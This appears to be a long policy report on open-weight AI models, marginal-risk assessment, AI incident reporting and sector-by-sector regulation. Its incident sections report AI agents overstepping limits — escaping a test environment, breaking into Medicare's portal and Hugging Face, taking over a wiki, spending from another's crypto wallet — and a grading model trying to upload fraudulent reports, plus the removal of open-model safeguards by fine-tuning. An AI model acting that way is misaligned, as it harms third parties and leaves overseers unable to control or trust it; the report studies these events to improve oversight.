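A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. But the largest models need powerful hardware. According to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). Even at four bits each, they would fill 550 gigabytes of memory, over 30 times what an ordinary laptop has. A small organisation would usually rent such a model from a hosting company, which gives it less privacy but still lets it change hosts.

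Users can also fine-tune an open model by training it further on their own examples, for instance in a language the developer neglected. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that this spreads the power to decide how a model should behave, which one company holds when the model is closed.

Open-weight models also help safety researchers, some of whom study what happens inside a model as it works, which they can't do if they only see its answers. Researchers can also repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. But developers of open-weight models rarely publish the training data, so outsiders often can't tell where a bias came from or whether the data included the test questions.

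A developer gives up control of a model by releasing it openly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that the developer can't recall existing copies or ensure that they all receive safety updates. By default, the developer also can't see how people use the model. A hosting company can monitor its own servers for misuse, but it can't monitor a criminal who runs the model at home.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough to retrain an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards by accident. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, the company that released GLM-5.3. Z.ai's strategy depends on open models, so these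 statements are admissions against its own interest.

### Dependence, monoculture and defence

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of relying on a few AI models to the Windows worms of the 2000s, programs that copied themselves from one machine to the next. So many computers ran Windows that a single flaw could let an attacker into banks, schools and homes. Similarly, a message that tricks one AI model into leaking files might work against every product built on it. If the products used different models, fewer of them would fail at once.

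Open models only help with this if people use a variety of them. Tse and colleagues warn that a large share of products could be built on a few popular open models and inherit their flaws. These flaws would be harder to fix than those in Windows, because Microsoft could send a patch to its users, while the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that each company adopts it. Fine-tuning makes products differ somewhat, but a product built on Kimi probably keeps many of Kimi's weaknesses.

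The argument that open models reduce market power also has limits. Companies that can switch to an open model are harder to overcharge, and a start-up can build on one without paying for the original training. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and cloud computing. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which would sell much of the computing that open models run on.

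The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This argument applies well to organisations that would never pass a company's vetting for early access, and to those that can't send their code to an outside supplier. But an open release reaches attackers on the same day as defenders, and defenders lose some information because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, it is easier to monitor how people use a closed model.

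### The marginal risk test

Both sides can list benefits and dangers indefinitely, so researchers have tried to ask a narrower question. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and information. Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps, and in February 2024 they applied them to software that searches for security flaws automatically:

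1. *Identify the threat.* A lone hacker, a small group or a state uses an open model to find flaws.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a system can be broken into.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Defenders could run the same tools first. They also paid rewards for bug reports and layered their protections so that one flaw was not enough.
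4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that closed models would reliably stop such people, since searching for flaws is often legitimate work.
5. *Ask how easily defenders could respond.* They could add language models to their own tools, and some researchers had already used one to improve a popular fuzzer.
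6. *State the assumptions.* Defenders would keep their better access to good tools and invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could tune an open image model to depict a particular person, some of these models ran on a phone, and they had already caused clear harm. The test therefore doesn't always favour openness. The evidence was also thin, because six of the seven earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined had left out or only partly covered some of the test's steps. Incomplete studies can't show whether open models are dangerous or safe.

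The answer for hacking has changed since 2024. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks, which a fuzzer can't do, so the comparison in step 2 is no longer very reassuring. The assumptions in step 6 also look weaker, because many organisations install patches slowly.

How much risk GLM-5.3 adds depends on the comparison. It adds a lot compared with the tools of 2024, but compared with closed models that have similar skills, it adds only the risk that those models' safeguards and monitoring prevent. That may not be much if criminals can easily get around the safeguards. If an open model is the first to reach a dangerous ability, however, no existing tool is comparable, so its marginal risk is its total risk. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and light checks for those far behind.

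The test can also mislead when people apply it to successive releases. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 10 per cent more effective than the last one did. Each release looks tolerable on its own, but after ten of them attackers are about 2.6 times as effective. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation and want developers to review it periodically. A simple precaution would be to compare each model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival.

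Tse and colleagues also make the acceptable level of danger depend on how much harm a society can absorb. The same model might be safe to release after hospitals have replaced their old software but not before. This fits the resilience agenda well, but they leave the assessment of resilience to "holistic judgment", and a developer eager to release will probably judge society to be resilient. The marginal risk test also does not settle whether to publish a model, because it leaves out the benefits of a release and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

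### Can a release be safe if nobody can undo it?

Opponents of open release worry most about making a mistake that nobody can correct. If a closed model turns out to help people make pathogens, its developer can block those requests or shut the model down the same day. The developer of an open model can only warn the authorities, because it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

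The signatories of the July letter reply that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice. This is true, and there are examples from several AI companies. But publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, while theft of a closed model's weights is only a possibility.

A second reply is that few people can run or retrain the largest models, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Tse and colleagues make this point but add that it is only partly reassuring, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which people with far less skill can then download.

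The most promising response is to filter hazardous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Retraining can quickly undo a model's refusal to share what it knows, but teaching it the missing knowledge is much harder. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards only after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

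Filtering training data doesn't fully prevent misuse, because an attacker can give the model the missing papers and ask for help with them, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model that knew nothing about security flaws would be bad at writing secure code. Narayanan and Kapoor also classify making models "forget" dual-use abilities as a form of nonproliferation. Filtering has much the same purpose, so supporters of open models may have to accept a little nonproliferation in how a model is trained to justify releasing it.

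### Who makes open models, and why governments care

The supply now comes from several countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, Ergo is American and Mistral Large 4 comes from a company in Paris. Amazon (2026) published a comparison when it released Ergo on 1 December. The scores are percentages of tasks completed on the first attempt:

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE, a coding test | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private software tasks |
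|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |

The best open models beat two strong closed ones on DeepSWE but were well behind on the other two tests. Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses, which may have helped Ergo. Cornelißen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Ergo 38 on an independent index. Ergo comes with Amazon's own licence, which is fairly generous but not open source. Criminals can ignore the kind of licence terms that bind honest companies.

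The US government has officially supported open models since July 2025, when its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) left the decision to release weights to developers but promised them a supportive environment. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (NHPR, 2026). Two months later the administration decided to exempt open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported. The exemption reportedly covers open models made by American companies (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess, 2026).

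So the government asks to test closed models, which a company could still withdraw, but exempts open models, even though nobody can withdraw them. Tse and colleagues instead recommend stricter thresholds for open models. The American policy is partly defensible because open models were about four months behind closed ones in early 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, so officials will usually have tested a closed model with similar skills first. But testing the closed model won't show how easily somebody can remove the open model's safeguards. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, adds that open models may face review later if their abilities jump.

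Developers can't be sure which models the administration's testing framework covers, because the administration had still not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) discusses this confusion in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Stan (2026) found in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that a national security technology strategy from August did not mention open weights. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models.

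American policy alone can't determine the supply of open models. If China required its companies to get a licence before publishing weights, it couldn't take back models that people had already downloaded, but it would have some influence over how many of the world's best open models were released in future.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the "global default" for open models. US officials see the popularity of a country's models as a source of influence. In its 2025 action plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race", the US federal government says that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Businesses and universities abroad that build on American models may also come to depend on American tools and cloud services.

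Even people worried about safety now argue in these terms. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) says the United States should make safer open models a national priority or leave the field to China.

Competition between governments complicates the use of open models as an alternative to an AI race. A government that supports them to beat a rival may stop when they start to help the rival. Some American officials already worried in 2025 that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). Competition could also push developers to release weights before they finish testing them. Still, this differs from a race to build superintelligence first, because a country can't keep a decisive advantage to itself if it publishes the model that provides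 it.

### Between open and closed

Developers can give people much of what they want from open models without publishing the weights immediately, or at all. The simplest way is to delay publication and first sell access through their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and fix problems. Z.ai and Moonshot both waited about two weeks. A delay would be more useful if its length depended on what defenders had done. For instance, a company whose model could attack a particular browser could wait until most users had installed the fix.

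Another option is to give vetted researchers access. If they download the weights, a single leak can defeat the restriction. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights soon leaked online. It is safer to let researchers study the model's inner workings on the developer's machines. That preserves much of the benefit for safety research, but the developer can turn away its critics, so an independent body should probably choose who gets access. Vetted access also doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep its data on site.

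Governments can also pay for computing. Publishing a trillion-parameter model doesn't help a university that can't afford to run it. The American action plan would expand the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, models and data, some of them provided by private companies. It would also encourage a market for large amounts of computing over short periods, without the long contracts that cloud companies often require. The signatories of the July letter want wider access to computing too, along with shared datasets and testing tools.

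Public computing works with closed models as well as open ones, so a government can fund it before deciding what to do about dangerous releases. Unlike open weights alone, it can also reduce researchers' dependence on the few companies that own large data centres. But the researchers then depend on a public budget, and a laboratory that loses its allocation may have to abandon a project.

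## Reporting and learning from AI incidents

A government that lets many people use powerful AI needs to hear quickly when something goes wrong. In an AI incident, an AI system causes or nearly causes harm through accident, misuse or its own unintended behaviour. If the people involved report the incident, others can fix the same weakness before it causes more harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor especially need this kind of evidence because they distrust the alternatives. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that benchmarks measure progress in AI methods but are a poor guide to what happens when people use AI. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge that a model can memorise. Forecasts can have the same flaw. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines parity between humans and machines by performance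 on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance of parity by 2040, but that doesn't help predict whether AI will replace professionals.

Their example of what testing can miss is a tool that the health records company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

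Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some chatbot failures appear only when the model is used by the full range of real users. The paper describes using another model to find these failures from how users respond.

### The Medicare breach, step by step

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

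The agent got into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia, which runs Medicare, seems not to have noticed the breach. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency's inbox for public tip-offs. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They had already started to secure the portal when they confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

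After OpenAI emailed about its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the late disclosure. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

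The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and 29 more to send the email, and the other nine passed inside the Australian government. The government could have handled the email better, but most of the delay was OpenAI's.

### How aviation does it

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 flew into a Virginia mountain on its way to Washington, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

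The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and alerts whoever can fix the problem. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Airlines must report accidents immediately to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the airlines and the regulator and publishes its findings.

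In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported the incident, held the main evidence, and investigated its own agent. Other AI companies could learn only what OpenAI or the Australian government chose to publish, much as TWA's pilots depended on what United passed on.

Some of the gap between AI and aviation in learning from incidents would be hard to close even with the right institutions. A pilot knows about a near miss from being in the cockpit, while an AI company may have to search billions of records to find one. Airlines also fly the same aircraft for decades, so a lesson about one stays useful. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail differently.

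### What incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public record of AI failures. It relies on news reports, which editors sort into incidents. It therefore over-represents dramatic failures, famous companies and countries with a large English-language press. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan, the applicant may never find out, so journalists may never hear of it.

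Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. In *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray (2026) cites this 55 per cent rise as evidence that safeguards are falling behind. It may be, but the rise could also reflect greater use of AI or more press coverage of incidents. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, the number of incidents per use fell by about 22 per cent. And if 2,330 incidents occurred in each year, but the share that reached the press rose from 10 per cent to 15.5 per cent, the count would rise by almost exactly as much.

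Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how much people used AI and how thoroughly anyone looked for failures. For much the same reason, NASA warns against using its aviation reports to measure how often things go wrong.

Automated collection also introduces errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise them. It has at least two entries for the Hugging Face break-in, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and, a week later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). A count of the monitor's entries would therefore include this event at least twice.

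OpenAI's disclosures show how much incident counts depend on the search for incidents. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A chart by publication date would show a surge in the autumn, although OpenAI was then reporting what it had found in old records. Counts also depend on whether they measure cases or organisations warned. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026), over five times the number of cases it had published by mid-October.

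### Who has to report

Until recently, companies had few legal duties to report AI incidents. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California added reporting duties that September with SB 53, and New York did so in December, when its governor signed the RAISE Act. The OECD has also published a voluntary common framework for describing incidents.

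| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services |
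| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's developer | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
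| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The same harms | Usually 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| OECD common framework | Anyone who adopts it | Any AI incident | None | Whoever runs the local scheme |

Not all of these duties apply yet. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* calls the act's 72-hour reporting window much tighter than most European guidance. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* gives August 2026 as the start date for the rules on high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. They will now start on 2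 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The OECD framework is a voluntary, shared form with 29 criteria, such as what happened, who was harmed and what the system was doing. If regulators in different countries used it, they could more easily compare their records and notice when the same failure had happened more than once.

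These laws are weakest on near misses. Most of California's reporting triggers require somebody to have been hurt, whereas much of what is known about aviation safety comes from flights that landed safely. The EU's legal definition also excludes near misses, but its code of practice partly makes up for this. As *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) explains, companies that sign the code must reassess their safety plans if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. The code also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", a modest version of aviation's protection for pilots.

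California keeps individual incident reports confidential but will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but a yearly summary is too slow to warn a rival whose models have the same weakness. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add federal incident reporting and independent audits and override state law in some areas (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

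### What outsiders learned late in 2026

OpenAI's cases are an unusually good test of these rules, because the company has published so many dates.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders learned of OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a German wiki | May | Reportedly weeks before it became public | September, from Reuters |
| Activity on RubyGems, a software registry | May | Unclear | September, from outside researchers |
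| Medicare portal breach | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
| Hugging Face break-in | July | 19–20 July | 21 July |

The Hugging Face case looks by far the fastest, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen agents with forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how serious this was.

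OpenAI could also have learned from the Medicare breach, which happened three weeks before its agents got into Hugging Face. If the company had noticed the breach in June, it would have had time to stop its tests and tighten its controls. It discovered the Medicare breach only when it looked back after the Hugging Face one.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the EU, though it did tell the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably falls outside the Act, which exempts testing before a product goes on the market. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, which weakens the argument that the exemption applies. But an unreleased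 model did most of the damage, and OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting if that model had acted alone.

The EU's voluntary code is broader because its reporting commitments cover a model's whole life, not only the period after release (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code, which OpenAI has signed, also sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

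American law probably required less. Nobody died or was injured, so any duty to report under California law would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act had not taken effect. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the break-in shows the need for better information-sharing rules.

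None of the AI-specific laws in the first table clearly obliged OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Even a prompt report would have gone to a regulator in California or Brussels, not to the agency with the insecure portal. A duty to notify the victim would have been more useful. The Australian government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

The German wiki incident, in which OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant site, is harder to classify. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) notes that it doesn't fit well as either a security breach or serious harm. A European Commission spokesperson said on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas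 signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) stated that the company had not reported the wiki case and had filed nothing formal about RubyGems. The Commission would not disclose when the wiki report arrived, so outsiders can't check whether it was on time.

OpenAI responded to the criticism with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour. OpenAI has disclosed a good deal through this system, including an embarrassing case from 6 October in which a model it uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. The company has also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out the most serious alerts within 30 minutes. But OpenAI chooses what to disclose and can end the system at any time.

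The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model attacked three organisations during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment, despite the research exemption. Large fines would make companies take reporting seriously, but they could also discourage companies from searching old records for incidents nobody else knows about. Aviation partly avoids this problem by treating honest mistakes leniently and deliberate violations harshly.

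### Whistleblowers and outside researchers

Protecting outsiders who investigate AI incidents is a practical part of incident reporting, since outsiders exposed both the wiki and the RubyGems activity. The RubyGems researchers made public debate about that activity possible, though OpenAI disputes part of their findings. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

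California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and may not protect them if the danger they report is legal. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

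Researchers outside the companies have less protection. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid the probing needed to find dangerous behaviour, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. This would help with publicly available models, but not with the internal models behind the worst incidents of 2026.

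In OpenAI's failure in May, a team saw the warning signs, but the information never reached the people who needed it. Whistleblower laws would not have fixed this, because the team does not seem to have feared punishment. Companies have to solve this problem with clear rules on who must be told what.

### What incident reports miss

Reporting works best when many small failures come before a large one. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden collapse in American share prices, and regulators responded with new curbs such as automatic pauses in trading. They could learn from the crash because markets recovered, but an engineered pandemic might leave no chance to recover and learn.

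A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the chance of disaster per trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A thousand trials without a disaster are therefore compatible with a risk of 0.3 per cent per trial, which would be intolerable for something that companies do thousands of times a year. The calculation also assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, which may not be true for a more capable model.

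Near misses can give some warning. OpenAI's agents accessed the internet when forbidden to in May, accessed a government portal in June, and carried out a large intrusion in July. Someone following these incidents as they happened would have been worried well before the July intrusion. But this works only when a danger builds up in visible steps and somebody is looking for them.

Failures inside laboratories are the hardest to see because only the developer has the records. Hugging Face could detect intruders on its own servers, but it could not have seen a model misbehaving on the developer's computers. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* complained that almost everything known about that incident came from OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI later let the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate why the models behaved as they did, and the groups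 published their own report. This was closer to an aviation accident investigation, although no law guaranteed the groups access.

SB 53 gives California a limited view of how large developers use their models internally by requiring them to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. But a summary covers only what the company has looked for, so a developer that never searches its records will have no incidents to report and will look safer than OpenAI, which searched and published 19 cases. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring developers to keep their logs and letting independent inspectors search them, much as accident investigators use flight recorders. This would work only if governments can hire inspectors who know what to look for.

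## Regulating AI sector by sector

Many governments already employ people who know what to look for in a hospital, a bank or an aircraft. Under sectoral regulation, these existing authorities judge AI by what it does in their own field. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, whether a clerk or a model made it. The main alternative is a single authority that licenses models before anyone knows how people will use them.

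The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has published an argument for regulating AI sector by sector. Agencies can start with the powers they have, while a divided Congress may take years to pass a general AI law. Agencies also employ experts on each industry, and their expertise matters because no single set of rules could fit every use of AI. Lawfare describes the agencies' two main tools. In rulemaking, an agency writes general requirements after hearing from companies, researchers and the public. In adjudication, it applies existing law to a particular case, and the decision guides later ones.

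### An AI eye test, from submission to monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995 (FDA Law Blog, *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*). Its list of such devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, from 1,451 a year earlier (The Medical Futurist, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). About 76 per cent are in radiology (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026).

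One well-known entry is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. An ordinary clinic can use the result to decide whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images first.

Nothing similar was on sale, so the developer applied through the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. It submitted a study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those who didn't. In April 2018 the FDA authorised the software only for detecting more than mild disease.

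Later developers can often avoid a new clinical trial by using a process called 510(k), which requires them to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA Law Blog found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on an earlier version of the list, or 96 per cent, had gone through this process. The process makes approval much cheaper, but small differences can add up when each developer compares its product with the previous one.

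Software updates are awkward for a regulator used to hardware, because a developer could retrain a model every month. For retinal software like LumineticsCore, the FDA requires a written protocol defining which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and developers must make a new submission for any such change. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, developers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan listing the future changes they may make and the tests the new version must pass. If the FDA approves it, they can make those changes without applying again.

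Once a medical device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, usually within 30 days. This works better for a pacemaker that stops than for software that misses an eye disease. The patient goes home reassured, and if their sight gets worse two years later, people may not connect it with the eye test. Regularly comparing the software's results with specialists' diagnoses would be more likely to reveal such errors.

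The Medical Futurist reports that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model by September 2026. Outsiders might not spot every such function, since the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* only encourages companies to mention it in their public summaries. Many people ask chatbots about their symptoms, but a company that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims can usually avoid FDA review, because American law classifies software as a medical device mainly by its intended use. As a result, the FDA scrutinises an AI tool that only tests eyes much more than a chatbot that discusses any disease.

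### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Car manufacturers in the US certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve cars before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. Much of NHTSA's evidence about these systems therefore comes from public roads, whereas the FDA had the results of the retinal study before the first sale.

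On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, had left out the dragging.

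Reporting after the fact works better for vehicles than for medical software, because a serious crash leaves witnesses, police records and damaged cars. But the regulators still depended on the company for some of the information, and the public was sharing the road with a system that NHTSA had not approved.

### Rules that speed adoption

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good rules can speed a technology up by removing legal doubt, though opponents of regulation often assume that it slows technology down. For example, the ESIGN Act of 2000 barred American courts from rejecting a contract merely because it was electronic, which helped people trust online transactions.

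Drones are another example. Before 2016, an American business that wanted to fly a small drone generally needed its own exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration. The 2016 rules replaced these case-by-case exemptions with standard conditions, such as passing a test, keeping the drone in sight and generally staying below 400 feet. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly.

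Drones were also getting better and cheaper, so the rules weren't the only cause. Both reforms made something easier to do legally, so they are weak evidence about rules that add duties. They do suggest that a regulator should find out which specific doubt is holding people back. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of publishers, who are wary of AI companies partly because they can't bargain collectively. A regulator could oversee mandatory negotiations over the use of journalism in chatbots.

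### The EU's high-risk categories

The EU's AI Act covers most fields in one law. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Existing product and financial regulators do some of the enforcement, so the EU still regulates AI partly by sector.

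Narayanan and Kapoor object that risk may vary more within a field like insurance or hiring than between fields. An employer might use AI to read the text on scanned application forms or to reject applicants automatically. Both uses fall under "hiring", although the second is far more serious. They also worry that rules that recognise only fully automated decisions and human decisions will discourage companies from trying intermediate kinds of oversight.

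The Act partly addresses the first objection by exempting systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. The form-reading software would probably be exempt, but its provider would still have to document why, which seems tolerable for a large company but annoying for a start-up.

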